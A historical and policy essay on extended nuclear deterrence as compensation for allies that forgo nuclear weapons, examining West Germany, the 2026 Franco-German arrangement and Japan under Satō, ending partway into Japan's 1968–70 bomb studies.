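# Extended nuclear deterrence as compensation for allies that forgo nuclear weapons

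## What a nuclear guarantee promises and why it is hard to believe

Extended nuclear deterrence is a nuclear-armed state's threat to use its nuclear weapons in response to an attack on an ally. A promise to defend an ally in this way is called a nuclear guarantee, or nuclear umbrella, and the state that makes it is the guarantor. The United States has made such promises since the early 1950s, mainly to the European members of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) and to Pacific allies such as Japan and South Korea. The Soviet Union gave its own guarantee to its allies in Eastern Europe during the Cold War. Over 30 countries rely on the American umbrella today, according to *U.S. Extended Nuclear Deterrence* (Rühle 2026).

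Besides deterring enemies and reassuring friends, the policy was meant to relieve allies of the need for their own arsenals. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that the world could have ten nuclear powers by 1970 and perhaps 15 to 20 by 1975 (Creedon 2026, *Extended Nuclear Deterrence*). There are nine today. *Friendly Proliferation*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes the arrangement as a bargain in which the United States supplies extended deterrence and its partners explicitly renounce nuclear ambitions. On that description, the guarantee compensates allies for forgoing nuclear weapons with a benefit large enough to make restraint worth choosing. This may be too neat, since South Korea and Taiwan stopped weapons programmes under heavy American pressure, and some other allies may never have wanted a bomb very much. How far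 the bargain worked also matters for AI governance, where some writers have proposed a comparable exchange for states that forgo building the most capable AI models.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT) recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) and binds all other parties not to acquire nuclear weapons. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea also have nuclear weapons, but the treaty does not recognise them as nuclear-weapon states. The treaty does not oblige anyone to defend a state that forgoes nuclear weapons. States outside the alliances have received only security assurances, which are weaker political statements. A positive assurance offers help if the state is attacked, and a negative one promises not to use nuclear weapons against it. Ukraine received assurances of this kind in 1994.

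### What the promise consists of

A guarantee usually begins with a treaty, but the treaties commit allies to less than the word "guarantee" suggests. Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty treats an attack on one member as an attack on all, but it leaves each member to take the action it deems necessary and does not mention nuclear weapons. Rühle, a former NATO official, thinks the term "nuclear guarantee", which is still in use, is mistaken. On his reading, the United States undertakes only that it "will not rule out" a nuclear response.

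Guarantors have supplemented these thin texts, most visibly with troops on the ally's soil, but also with nuclear weapons. By 1966, according to Creedon, the United States had over 7,000 nuclear weapons in western Europe, and its stock in South Korea peaked at about 1,000 in the same decade. It withdrew the last of its weapons from South Korea in 1991 but still keeps some in Europe, though far fewer than in 1966. Under an arrangement called nuclear sharing, some European allies also provide aircraft and crews and train to deliver American bombs, while the United States keeps custody of the bombs in peacetime. Freedman (2025) notes in *Europe's Nuclear Deterrent* that Germany has access to about 20 of these bombs at Büchel Air Base, subject to an American veto.

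Allies also want a say in nuclear planning. NATO has the Nuclear Planning Group, where governments discuss how the alliance might use its nuclear forces. Asia has no such body, though the United States has offered its allies there closer consultation on similar lines. Consultation never extends to the decision to use the weapons. Even an ally with a treaty, American troops and bombs on its territory, and a seat in the planning group still depends on what the American president chooses to do in a crisis.

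### Why risk one's own cities?

A state's threat to go to war over its own territory is easy to believe. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the American economist Thomas Schelling observed that no one seemed to doubt that federal troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt whether American troops would defend France. He treated the national boundary as a rough dividing line between threats that are credible even when unspoken and threats that a government has to make credible.

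The American guarantee became much harder to believe once the Soviet Union could absorb an American strike and still destroy American cities, because keeping the promise to West Germany might then mean the loss of New York or Chicago. Freedman concludes that no change in American weaponry could remove this problem as long as the Soviet Union could retaliate. Larger conventional forces might have allowed NATO to stop an invasion without nuclear weapons, but governments considered them too expensive. French leaders decided that no state would risk its own destruction to defend another.

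Rühle objects to critics' asking whether an American president would trade New York for London. The answer is always no, and Rühle thinks it should be, since a president's first duty is to his or her own country. But Washington never made such an unconditional promise. This defence explains how a guarantee can deter without being certain, but it gives an ally no reason to think the chance of help is large.

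Schelling's answer was that a guarantor can arrange in advance to have little choice but to fight. He compared this to an army that burns the bridge behind it. An enemy who might have expected the army to run must now expect it to fight, and must decide whether to start a battle. Troops abroad can serve the same purpose. When the American government asked Congress for authority to station divisions in Europe in peacetime, it argued explicitly that they were there to ensure that any attack on Europe would automatically involve the United States, not to hold off a superior Soviet army. The clearest example was West Berlin, an enclave inside East Germany, with a garrison of 7,000 Americans in an Allied force of about 12,000. Schelling described what so few soldiers could do: "Bluntly, they can die." A president could not lose thousands of troops there without responding. A force in this role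 is usually called a tripwire.

A government can also make a promise more believable by staking its reputation on it. Schelling saw the 1955 congressional resolution on Formosa (Taiwan), and the accompanying agreement with its government, as a public ritual that strengthened the American commitment by making retreat more humiliating. American promises also depended on each other, since a retreat from Berlin would have weakened Soviet belief in all the rest. But he thought such resolutions would carry less weight if Congress passed them for every small territory, and that an opponent would exploit any vagueness. The Western powers were firmly committed to their own sectors of Berlin but only vaguely to the city as a whole. When the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, they chose the lenient interpretation and did not oppose it by force.

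A president whose tripwire troops had been killed would surely respond, but perhaps only with conventional forces. Schelling's answer to this problem was the "threat that leaves something to chance". The guarantor threatens to join a fight that neither side can fully control, in which each side retaliates for its losses and the fighting may become nuclear even if neither government intended it to. The guarantor therefore does not have to claim that it would calmly decide to start a nuclear war. In Berlin, he wrote, the threat was "to initiate a process that may quickly get out of hand". According to Freedman, this became the working answer for NATO as a whole: nobody could be certain of an American nuclear response, but the possibility of one was enough to have a deterrent effect.

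It is harder to say how well the argument fits the facts. The Soviet Union never attacked West Berlin, and Joseph Nye, an American political scientist, gave the garrison part of the credit in a 2023 essay for Project Syndicate. But Soviet leaders may have had other reasons for staying out, including a lack of interest in starting a war. Schelling offered an account of incentives, illustrated with cases, and the absence of an attack cannot show which incentive kept Soviet leaders from attacking. An ally might also find the argument uncomfortable, because the process that may get out of hand would begin on the ally's territory.

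### Deterring an enemy and reassuring an ally

A nuclear guarantee is meant both to deter adversaries and to reassure allies. Sukin's *How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire* points out that American bombs are in Europe for both purposes. Denis Healey, the British defence secretary from 1964 to 1970, thought reassurance was by far the harder job. *Healey is Wrong* (Santoro and Glosserman, 2016) gives the usual version of his remark: it takes only 5 per cent credibility of American retaliation to deter the Soviets, but 95 per cent to reassure the allies. Credibility here means how likely the adversary or ally thinks the guarantor is to keep its promise. The figures are a rule of thumb, not measurements. Healey was still explaining his "theorem" two decades later, in WGBH's *Interview with Denis Healey, 1986*.

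Invented numbers show why the two percentages can lie so far apart. Suppose that an attacker would gain 10 by seizing an ally's territory and would lose 1,000 if the guarantor retaliated with nuclear weapons. If the attacker puts the chance of retaliation at q, the expected result of attacking is:

10 × (1 − q) − 1,000 × q

This turns negative once q exceeds 10/1,010, or about 1%. An attacker who saw only a 1% chance of retaliation would therefore still do better not to attack.

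No ally would feel safe with a 1% chance that its guarantor would act, even if that should be enough to deter an attack. The ally cannot know how much the attacker values the territory. If it is worth 100 to the attacker rather than 10, the threshold for deterrence rises to about 9%, and a 1% chance is no longer enough. The attacker may also misjudge the odds, or strike because waiting looks worse. In each of these cases the ally is invaded, with a 99% chance that its guarantor will stand aside. Freedman gives a similar account of the Cold War, in which the allies had reason to doubt that the United States would use nuclear weapons for their sake, while the Soviets feared it enough to be cautious. Visible deployments do not necessarily reassure allies either. A dissertation by Sorg found that foreign troops and nuclear weapons made citizens of host countries feel less need for defence without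 necessarily making them feel more protected.

Santoro and Glosserman argued in 2016 that Healey's ratio no longer applied. In their view the allies trusted Washington, and the main task was to deter North Korea, China and Russia, which were testing the alliances with moves too small to provoke a war. They quoted a Japanese participant in a strategy discussion who was confident that the United States would retaliate after a North Korean attack. "The problem is I won't care," he explained. "I'll be dead." His remark is a useful correction to Healey's ratio, because an ally wants to prevent the attack and values retaliation mainly as a threat. Santoro and Glosserman were also right about small provocations, because a 1% chance of nuclear war deters an invasion, but the chance of nuclear war over an uninhabited islet may be nil, and everybody knows it. Their claim that allies trusted Washington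 has not held up, since by June 2026 Creedon found allies more eager to know whether the nuclear umbrella would be there than at any time since the Cold War.

### When protection is worth more than a bomb

For the spread of nuclear weapons the ally's estimate matters more than the enemy's, because the ally decides whether to build. A simple condition sets out the choice. A state forgoes the bomb if

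pG + S ≥ N − C

where:

- p is the chance, in the ally's eyes, that the guarantor will keep its promise;
- G is the value of the protection if it does;
- S is the value of side benefits, such as civilian nuclear technology or a seat in allied councils;
- N is the value to the ally of an arsenal of its own;
- C is the cost of getting one, including the money, the danger of an attack before the weapons are ready, and any penalties that other states impose.

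Forgoing nuclear weapons is worthwhile for an ally when the promised protection, discounted for doubt that it will come, and the side benefits are together worth at least as much as an arsenal minus its costs.

For an ally with N = 80, C = 30, G = 60 and S = 8, the arsenal is worth 50 after costs. S supplies 8 of that, so pG must supply at least 42, which requires a p of at least 70%. Even if a 1% chance that the guarantee would be honored were enough to deter an attacker, this ally would still build a bomb at that probability. If the guarantor also threatens penalties worth 42, C rises to 72 and the arsenal is worth only 8 after costs. The side benefits alone match that, so the ally gives up the bomb even if it puts p at zero.

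In that case the guarantor has obtained restraint by coercion. Alliance coercion means pressing an ally to give up a weapons programme by threatening to withdraw protection, troops, loans or technology. It works by raising C, whereas compensation has to work through pG + S. The results can look identical from outside, because either way the ally is under a nuclear umbrella and has no nuclear weapons.

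Threats to withdraw protection are awkward to classify, because "We will defend you if you do not build" and "we will stop defending you if you do" describe the same policy. A reasonable rule is to classify them by what the ally had before. New or firmer protection offered in return for restraint counts as compensation. If the ally already had the protection for other reasons, the threat to remove it counts as a penalty, under C. If the guarantor would defend the ally whatever it built, the protection does not directly encourage restraint. Schelling, for example, thought that most of the American commitment to Europe would survive even if the NATO treaty lapsed, since the United States could not let the Soviets overrun West Germany.

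The two methods also conflict. Blankenship's dissertation asks why great powers reassure their allies when doing so gives up the leverage of threatening to abandon them. He is concerned with allies that leave the common defence to others, but the same problem applies to weapons programmes. If a guarantor convinces an ally that it will never leave, it raises p but makes its own threat to leave less believable. Threatening to leave may stop a programme this year but also give the ally a better reason to want one later.

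The condition is a simplification. Cabinets do not add up values on a single scale, and ministers in the same government may disagree about every term. The terms are also linked. A firm guarantee raises p, and it may also lower N, because a state that feels protected has less use for an arsenal. N may also be low for reasons unrelated to the guarantor, such as public revulsion at nuclear weapons, in which case neither compensation nor coercion explains much of the decision to forgo them.

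In the historical cases, the order of events is often the best evidence of whether an ally was compensated or coerced. Compensation is more likely if the government asked for firmer protection, received it and only then signed the NPT. Coercion is more likely if the government shut down a nuclear programme soon after its guarantor threatened to withhold loans or withdraw troops, even if both governments later praised the alliance.

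## West Germany: from nuclear ambition to a place in NATO planning

West Germany was among the best-protected American allies of the Cold War. It belonged to NATO, hosted hundreds of thousands of American troops, and had American nuclear weapons that its own forces trained to deliver. Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, calls this perhaps the strongest commitment the United States has made to any ally. West German leaders still looked for a way to get nuclear weapons in the 1950s, and the country did not sign the NPT until November 1969, more than a year after the treaty opened for signature.

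### A promise with gaps

In 1954 Konrad Adenauer, West Germany's first chancellor, renounced the production of nuclear weapons as part of the settlement that gave his country sovereignty and a place in NATO. Lanoszka (2018) notes in *Atomic Assurance* that the promise covered only production on West German territory. Adenauer could still make weapons abroad with partners, or accept them from another country, without breaking it. When President Kennedy later asked whether he would keep the promise, Adenauer said that he would, but that it was legally valid only as long as "circumstances remain unchanged". He added that John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, had accepted this reading. American officials investigated this claim in 1962 and could not confirm it.

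Adenauer had begun to doubt American protection well before that conversation. Under its New Look policy, the Eisenhower administration aimed to rely more on nuclear weapons and less on expensive troops. West Germans doubted that the United States would answer a limited attack with massive nuclear retaliation, and they knew that their country would be the battlefield if it did. A NATO exercise in 1955 simulated a nuclear war in Europe and put West German casualties at over five million. Then, in July 1956, the *New York Times* reported that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Admiral Arthur Radford, wanted to cut the US Army by a third. The administration tried to dispel the story, but Adenauer wrote to Dulles that "Europe including Germany is losing confidence in the reliability of the United States". In another letter that autumn, he predicted that American troops would leave Germany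 within four years.

In October 1956 Adenauer appointed his minister for atomic affairs, Franz Josef Strauss, minister of defence. By December 1957 West Germany had quietly begun a joint nuclear weapons project with France and Italy. Producing the weapons on French territory would have kept to the letter of the 1954 promise, and Adenauer had mentioned that possibility at a press conference in February. American officials knew that the three governments were working on something together, but not how far it involved nuclear weapons. The partners did not see the project as a challenge to NATO. Soon after it started, Adenauer also privately asked Washington for modern weapons.

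Charles de Gaulle cancelled the project in June 1958, soon after he returned to power in France, and kept the French bomb for France alone. His decision, rather than American protection or pressure, ended the one project that might have given West Germany a bomb. West Germany never started another. It had no obvious partner after 1958, and other governments would probably have detected and condemned a programme at home. But it built a large civilian nuclear industry. The American political scientist George Quester estimated in 1970 that West German power stations would be able to produce enough plutonium for 200 bombs a year within several years. Analysts call the technical ability to build a bomb fairly quickly nuclear latency.

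### The Multilateral Force

American officials worried through most of the 1960s that a later West German government would try again. In December 1964 President Lyndon Johnson told the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, that if they left the problem unsolved, some German teenager might become a "little Hitler" within a few years. As a remedy, Washington had been promoting the Multilateral Force (MLF), a fleet that NATO allies would own and pay for together. In its best-known version, 25 surface ships would have carried 200 American Polaris missiles, with sailors from several countries in every crew so that no government could seize a ship. West Germany would have become part-owner of a nuclear force, but the United States would have kept a veto over firing the missiles.

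Kennedy had thought the Germans might lose interest in the MLF "once they realized how little they were getting for their money", but Bonn became its only firm supporter. West German leaders hoped it would tie American nuclear forces to the defence of Europe, and they did not want to rank below Britain and France. They also made use of American fears. Ministers argued in public that the MLF would strengthen moderates at home and prevent "nationalistic adventures", while privately assuring Washington that they did not intend to seek nuclear weapons. The archival evidence is therefore hard to interpret, because Bonn could gain from exaggerating its interest in a bomb.

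Several governments helped end the MLF. Britain wanted to keep its own deterrent and was already angry that Washington had cancelled Skybolt, an American missile that British plans depended on. De Gaulle at first thought the MLF might keep the Germans from building their own force, but later campaigned against it because it would have tied Western Europe more closely to the United States. Other allies thought it would cost too much for a marginal improvement in deterrence. The Soviet Union, urged on by Poland and East Germany, came to reject any non-proliferation treaty that left room for such a fleet. Johnson's administration quietly gave up on the MLF between late 1964 and early 1965.

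### Nuclear sharing and the wording of the NPT

American officials called the MLF a "hardware" solution because it would have given allies a share in the weapons themselves. They replaced it with a "software" solution, a say in planning for weapons that the United States already kept in Europe. In 1965 Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, admitted to his West German counterpart that there was "no rational plan" for using the nuclear weapons in Europe. He proposed a small planning committee the same year, and in December 1966 NATO created the Nuclear Planning Group. The United States, Britain, Italy and West Germany had permanent seats, and other allies took turns. France has never joined. In 1969 NATO agreed that, if time allowed for consultation, the views of the country on or from whose territory the weapons would be used should carry special weight.

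Nuclear sharing, which NATO had begun in the late 1950s, continued alongside the new group. Since the 1960s, coded locks have prevented anyone without authorisation from arming the American bombs kept in host countries. In a war, the American president would have to release the weapons before American personnel could unlock them and let the host's pilots take off. The West German government therefore could not have used the bombs on its own, though its pilots could have dropped them on American orders.

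Disagreement over whether this counted as spreading nuclear weapons was the main obstacle to a non-proliferation treaty. The American draft of August 1965 banned the transfer of nuclear weapons into a non-nuclear state's national control, which left room for a jointly owned force. The Soviet draft of the following month would have ended nuclear sharing. It banned non-nuclear states, including their troops under alliance command, from any part in the ownership, control or use of nuclear weapons.

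Washington and Moscow had a growing interest in a compromise, especially after China tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964. In Lanoszka's account, Moscow softened its line on nuclear sharing, and in exchange Washington finally disavowed the MLF. By December 1966 the negotiators had largely settled the wording of Articles I and II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under Article I, nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever", directly or indirectly. Under Article II, the other parties promise not to receive such weapons or control over them, and not to make their own.

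The articles of the Non-Proliferation Treaty do not mention delivery aircraft, joint planning, or bombs that remain in American custody on an ally's soil. In 1967 the United States gave its allies a written interpretation stating that the treaty dealt only with what it prohibited. Under this interpretation, the United States could station nuclear weapons in allied countries because doing so involved no transfer of weapons or control "unless and until a decision were made to go to war", when the treaty would no longer apply. American diplomats showed the interpretation to their Soviet counterparts, who did not object, and the administration made it public in 1968 when it sent the treaty to the Senate. The lack of a Soviet objection was weaker than explicit agreement, and states outside NATO have disputed the interpretation since.

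Moscow gained a good deal from the treaty. The phrase "any recipient whatsoever" covers alliances as well as states, so it ruled out the MLF and anything like it. If West Germany signed, Article II would also bar it from buying a bomb or building one abroad with partners, which Adenauer's promise had not done. In return, the Soviet Union tolerated an existing arrangement that left the weapons in American hands.

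### Why Bonn signed

The treaty was unpopular with West German conservatives. Shortly before his death in 1967, Adenauer compared the draft to the Morgenthau Plan, a wartime American scheme to strip Germany of its heavy industry. Kurt Kiesinger, chancellor from 1966 to 1969, led a coalition divided over the treaty and did not sign it. Willy Brandt, West Germany's first Social Democratic chancellor, signed it on 28 November 1969, about five weeks after taking office.

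His government signed the treaty on the condition that American extended deterrence would continue, according to Rühle. It also declared that the treaty must not obstruct European unification, hamper the civilian nuclear industry or imply that West Germany recognised East Germany. The reference to unification mattered because, on the American interpretation, a future federal European state could inherit the French or British arsenal. West Germany would not ratify the treaty until Euratom, the European Community's atomic energy organisation, had agreed on inspections with the International Atomic Energy Agency. That took until 1973, and West Germany ratified in May 1975.

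These conditions support the view that protection and a voice in planning satisfied Bonn. So do papers from the preceding years, in which West German leaders worried mostly about whether the Americans would stay and fight. Adenauer's letters of 1956 are about troops. In a memorandum of September 1966, the West German defence ministry complained that the American attitude to escalation seemed "hesitating and uncommitted". The timing fits this view less well. If the seat in the Nuclear Planning Group had been enough, Bonn could have signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty when it opened in July 1968, but it waited another 16 months. The view also doesn't easily explain why Adenauer pursued a joint bomb project while American troops and a treaty already protected his country.

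Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, concludes that protection was not enough and that Washington also had to threaten West Germany with military abandonment. In Miller's account of the theory, an ally in a dangerous position can never be sure that its guarantor will stay, so it wants both a guarantee and its own bomb. The guarantor must therefore threaten to leave if the ally builds one and promise to stay if it does not. The threat works only if the ally depends heavily on the guarantor's forces. The theory explains Adenauer's behaviour in 1957 well. It also fits a wider pattern, since by Gerzhoy's count 12 of 27 states under American protection explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War.

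To explain why West Germany signed the treaty in 1969, Gerzhoy relies heavily on a February 1968 conversation between Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, and Rainer Barzel, who led the Christian Democrats in parliament and had come as Kiesinger's envoy. According to the American transcript, Rostow warned that if West Germany refused to sign and built its own weapons, it would "tear apart the Alliance" and enter a period in which "you might well be destroyed". Gerzhoy also points out that Kiesinger, at first a loud critic of the treaty, was privately promising by the end of 1967 not to obstruct it.

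Lanoszka finds this evidence too weak. West German leaders had already decided against building a bomb, so Rostow was threatening them over something they did not plan to do. Barzel apparently left the threat out of his written summary for Kiesinger, and Kiesinger never signed. Johnson's administration had chosen a policy of "patience, explanation and friendly persuasion", and Kiesinger's earlier hostility may have been a bargaining position. The omission from Barzel's summary seriously weakens Gerzhoy's case, although Barzel could have passed the warning on in person. Kiesinger also softened his tone during 1967, before Rostow spoke to Barzel, so some earlier pressure would have to account for the change.

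American threats to withdraw troops did little to make West Germany pay its share of their cost. Washington wanted Bonn to buy enough American arms to offset the foreign exchange spent on stationing the troops there. In October 1963 Secretary of State Dean Rusk privately told the West German defence minister that Bonn must meet its payments if it wanted the troops to remain, but the next day he publicly promised that six divisions would stay as long as they were needed. McNamara later repeated the link between payments and troops. Yet in the first year of the 1964 agreement West Germany paid only $267 million of the $1.14 billion due. American pressure was more effective with the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests above ground, which Bonn signed for the sake of the alliance despite fearing that it would help East Germany win diplomatic recognition. Signing that treaty, however, cost no money,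 and West Germany had no nuclear weapons to test.

Miller also asks Gerzhoy why allies start weapons programmes if they can expect their guarantor to coerce them. He suggests that the United States had no reputation for enforcing non-proliferation until the 1970s, so Bonn may not have seen the pressure coming. He also finds it unclear what Washington had to offer alongside its threats. On Gerzhoy's own evidence, the end of the MLF weakened American assurances and led Bonn to consider nuclear weapons again, even though American troops were still in West Germany.

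Lanoszka himself argues that fear of American troop withdrawals prompted West German interest in the bomb, and that American coercion did little to end it. In his account, American and Soviet concessions on the NPT helped but were not enough, and Bonn signed because its domestic politics changed. This explains when Bonn signed better than either rival explanation does, because Brandt wanted to improve relations with the Soviet bloc and signing removed one of Moscow's main grievances. It explains the terms less well, since Brandt still insisted on continued American protection even though he had his own reasons to sign. The events of 1967 also weaken Lanoszka's emphasis on troops. An agreement among the three governments that year allowed the United States to withdraw 35,000 military personnel and Britain 5,000, but West Germany did not start a new weapons project in response. Lanoszka could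 answer that his theory concerns large withdrawals that the guarantor makes alone, and that West Germany had helped to negotiate these.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating the decision not to build a bomb and the decision to sign the treaty as one. De Gaulle had ended the joint project in 1958, and by the late 1960s Bonn was mainly bargaining over whether to give up its freedom to try again. In return it received a seat in the planning group, wording that protected nuclear sharing, and the expectation of continued American protection. This looks like compensation, though Bonn was giving up fairly little. West German leaders would have known without Rostow's warning that a national bomb would alarm every neighbour and might provoke a Soviet attack, and those dangers were a strong reason not to build one, whatever Washington threatened. Korda (2018) argues from the West German and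 South Korean cases that an ally tends to keep its options open when it faces only assurance or only coercion. The advice to combine them is sensible, but Bonn kept its options open for a decade while Washington was trying some of both.

### Germany and the French offer in 2026

The bargain of the 1960s is still largely in place, and Germany strengthened its commitment in the Two Plus Four Treaty of 1990, which settled the terms of reunification, by renouncing the production, possession and control of nuclear weapons. Chancellor Friedrich Merz has cited that treaty in rejecting a German bomb. In a Körber Foundation survey of November 2025, 82% of Germans opposed having their own nuclear weapons. According to *Germany and nuclear deterrence*, an analysis from the Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW) in Warsaw, Germany could probably build them within a few years if it were determined to and conditions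 were favourable. It still has a uranium enrichment plant at Gronau, but German companies make neither submarine-launched missiles nor medium-range ballistic missiles. Payne (2026), in *German Nuclear Independence From Washington?*, names the Russian threat and the American commitment to NATO among the conditions that could change German policy.

Germany has also paid to stay in nuclear sharing. The Tornado aircraft that would carry the American bombs at Büchel are ageing, and for years parts of the Social Democrats, the Greens and the Left Party opposed buying a successor for this role. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the government ordered American F-35s, which are due to replace the Tornados after 2027. OSW notes that German participation would gradually have ended without them. Even so, 62% of respondents in the same Körber survey were sceptical about relying on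 American nuclear deterrence, and 75% favoured efforts to bring Germany under a French and British umbrella.

President Emmanuel Macron made his offer in a speech on 2 March 2026. He announced a larger French arsenal and a concept he called "forward deterrence". Under it, France may occasionally send nuclear-capable fighters to allied bases, discuss nuclear questions with interested allies, and invite them to join its nuclear exercises. He named Germany among eight possible partners. At the same time, France and Germany set up a nuclear steering group to discuss doctrine and the right mix of conventional forces, missile defence and French nuclear weapons. In a joint declaration, they said the cooperation "will add to, not substitute for" NATO's nuclear deterrence and nuclear sharing, as Defense News reported.

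Elbridge Colby, the American under secretary of defence for policy, called a "greater European complexion" for NATO's nuclear deterrence reasonable. In February he had promised that the United States would keep providing extended nuclear deterrence, while its conventional contribution in Europe would become "more limited and focused". If Lanoszka is right that allies judge a guarantee mainly by the troops behind it, this combination is uncomfortable for Germany, because it resembles what alarmed Adenauer in 1956. Merz has so far responded by talking to France and keeping the American arrangement, and has not started a nuclear weapons programme.

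The military cooperation began with a small exercise based at Nörvenich, near Cologne. On 16 July, two French Rafale fighters and two German Eurofighters practised aerial refuelling with an Airbus tanker. The Rafale can carry nuclear weapons, and Höller (2026), in *Backed by France, Macron sees Germany as nuclear-deterrence ‘vanguard’ in Europe*, reported that Nörvenich had temporarily hosted a nuclear-capable one. But the exercise did not simulate a nuclear attack, according to OSW's *Franco-German deterrence exercises and defence cooperation planning*, and the French armed forces ministry said it used no nuclear forces.

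On 17 July Merz promised that German conventional forces would take part in a French nuclear exercise before the end of the year. *German Military to Join French Nuclear Exercise for First Time* (Flatoff, 2026) cites a Politico report that they would do so in September in "Poker", France's main nuclear exercise. France holds Poker four times a year, and in it Rafales carry unarmed cruise missiles on a simulated nuclear raid. As far as was publicly known, no exercise with German participation had taken place by 25 October, according to *Merkposten* (Wiegold, 2026), a post on a German defence blog.

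British Typhoons have already escorted French Rafales on a simulated nuclear strike, flown over the Mediterranean on 20 and 21 October without nuclear weapons on board. In *France, UK carry out joint airborne nuclear-strike exercise for first time* (Ruitenberg, 2026), one analyst called this a revolution for a French force that had operated alone since the 1960s. German Eurofighters could also escort the Rafales, which would give Germany a supporting role in a French nuclear mission, much like the role some NATO allies would play in an American one by attacking enemy air defences.

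For now the French arrangement supplements the American guarantee and could not replace it. Unlike the United States, France provides no bombs for German aircraft. It has offered visits by its own aircraft, consultation and a role in exercises, but only the French president could order a French nuclear strike. Rühle adds that the French and British arsenals together are much smaller and less varied than the American one, and are not backed by American conventional power. Merz presents the cooperation as complementary. His defence minister, Boris Pistorius, has called the American guarantees indispensable and said that the debate about a European deterrent sends the wrong signal.

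French policy does share one purpose with the MLF. According to OSW, Paris hopes that forward deterrence will reduce calls for national nuclear weapons elsewhere in Europe, particularly in Germany. That would require Germans to expect the offer to last, but a later French president could drop most of the commitments in the July declaration. France elects a new president in 2027, and the candidate of the nationalist National Rally could win. The party opposes joint defence initiatives of this kind, arguing that they could undermine French sovereignty.

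## Japan: American protection and the capacity to build a bomb

Unlike West Germany, Japan never took part in nuclear sharing or sat in a nuclear planning group. Its 1960 security treaty with the United States promised help against an armed attack but did not mention nuclear weapons. Japan had no firmer commitment when China tested its first nuclear weapon on 16 October 1964. Eisaku Satō, who became prime minister about three weeks later, wanted a more definite promise.

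### What Satō asked for and what Johnson promised

Satō's predecessor, Hayato Ikeda, thought the Chinese test mattered little militarily and that the real problem was its political and psychological effect on Asia. The Cabinet Research Office, an intelligence agency under the cabinet, asked Kei Wakaizumi, a scholar of international politics, for a report on the test. According to *Deliberations on Japanese Nuclear Policy During the Sato Administration* (Kishi 2018), Wakaizumi saw some logic in calls for a Japanese bomb, because the American umbrella might become less reliable once China had hydrogen bombs and rockets to carry them. But Japan would need a large arsenal that could survive an attack, and he thought it could not afford one. He also expected strong opposition from Washington. He advised the government to get firm confirmation of the American umbrella and to keep the ability to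 build a bomb, in case that became unavoidable, by developing nuclear energy and launching satellites on Japanese rockets.

The report was dated 2 December, and Kishi finds it hard to believe that it did not influence Satō. If it did, he still had not made up his mind by the end of the month. On 29 December Satō told the American ambassador, Edwin Reischauer, in private that if the other fellow had nuclear weapons, it was "only common sense" to have them oneself. He said the Japanese public was not ready for this but could be educated. He added that he had found the weapons cost much less than people assumed. In his telegram, published in the U.S. Department of State's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1964–1968, Volume XXIX, Part 2, Japan* (2006), Reischauer found Satō's frankness refreshing but saw "grave dangers" in it, and concluded that Satō needed more American guidance than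 Ikeda had.

Two weeks later, on 12 January 1965, Satō met President Johnson at the White House. Johnson told him that since Japan had no nuclear weapons and the United States did, the United States would provide its nuclear deterrent if Japan needed it for its defence. When Johnson asked whether that was mainly what Satō wanted to know, Satō said it was, but that he could not ask it publicly. In a larger meeting straight afterwards, Satō said he could see why people might argue that Japan should match China's bomb, but that this was not Japan's policy. The next day he told Defence Secretary McNamara that if China and Japan went to war, he wanted the United States to retaliate at once with nuclear weapons, according to The Japan Times' *Sato wanted U.S. ready to nuke China*.

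Johnson promised much less in public. The American Presidency Project's *Joint Statement Following Meetings With the Prime Minister of Japan* (1965) records only a commitment to defend Japan against "any armed attack from the outside". If Schelling was right that a government makes a promise believable by staking its reputation on it, a private promise does little to deter an enemy. Johnson's private promise could reassure Satō, but it gave China no new reason for caution.

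Washington did have something like compensation in mind. A State Department paper for the visit said that the military partnership had to remain "more attractive to Japan than the alternatives", and named independent defence as one of them. But there is little sign that Johnson saw the nuclear promise as a concession. The summary his staff gave him the day before did not list a nuclear guarantee among the "good news for Sato". The items it did list included a wider role for a joint committee on Okinawa, which the United States still governed, and permission for former residents of the Bonin Islands to visit family graves.

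Satō asked again in November 1967, explaining that the Emperor had stressed Japan's security to him before he left Tokyo. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation* from this meeting, Johnson answered that the United States would carry out its commitment as long as he was president. He then spent much of the meeting pressing Satō to buy $500 million of American securities and to give more money to Southeast Asia. In the department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from Satō's talk with McNamara on the same visit, McNamara said that American promises to Japan carried "unwritten assumptions" that Japan would let American forces use their bases, and that operations from Okinawa might one day require nuclear weapons there. In these two conversations the Americans wanted bases and money in return for protection. They did not ask Satō to forgo a bomb, though he told McNamara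 that Japan had no intention of making one.

### The Three Non-Nuclear Principles

In December 1967 Satō told a committee of the lower house that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or permit their introduction into the country. These commitments became the Three Non-Nuclear Principles. On 30 January 1968 he made them one of four "pillars" of a broader policy, alongside nuclear disarmament, the peaceful use of nuclear power and reliance on American nuclear deterrence. The lower house endorsed the principles in 1971.

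Two advisers, the political scientist Teiji Yabe and the former defence college president Kiichi Saeki, had made the case for this combination when they met Satō in March 1967. A report that Kishi links to the meeting argued that Japan could not match the Soviet arsenal, and that a Japanese bomb might look like distrust of the United States and so undermine the security treaty. Their advice differed from Satō's later policy in that they wanted Japan to take part in discussions about the deployment of American nuclear forces and to prepare for the possible introduction of American weapons, which the third principle ruled out.

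In January 1969, while discussing American bases on Okinawa, Satō astonished his own officials by telling the American ambassador that the principles were "nonsense". They made it harder for Japan to recover Okinawa on terms that the American military would accept. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Embassy in Japan to the Department of State*, his remark did not mean that Japan wanted nuclear weapons. Satō nevertheless won the Nobel Peace Prize for the principles in 1974.

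### The bomb studies of 1968–70

On the day Satō set out his four pillars, a study group commissioned by the Cabinet Research Office first met. Its members were a nuclear chemist, a journalist who covered disarmament and two political scientists. They produced a two-part report on whether Japan could build a nuclear force and whether it should.

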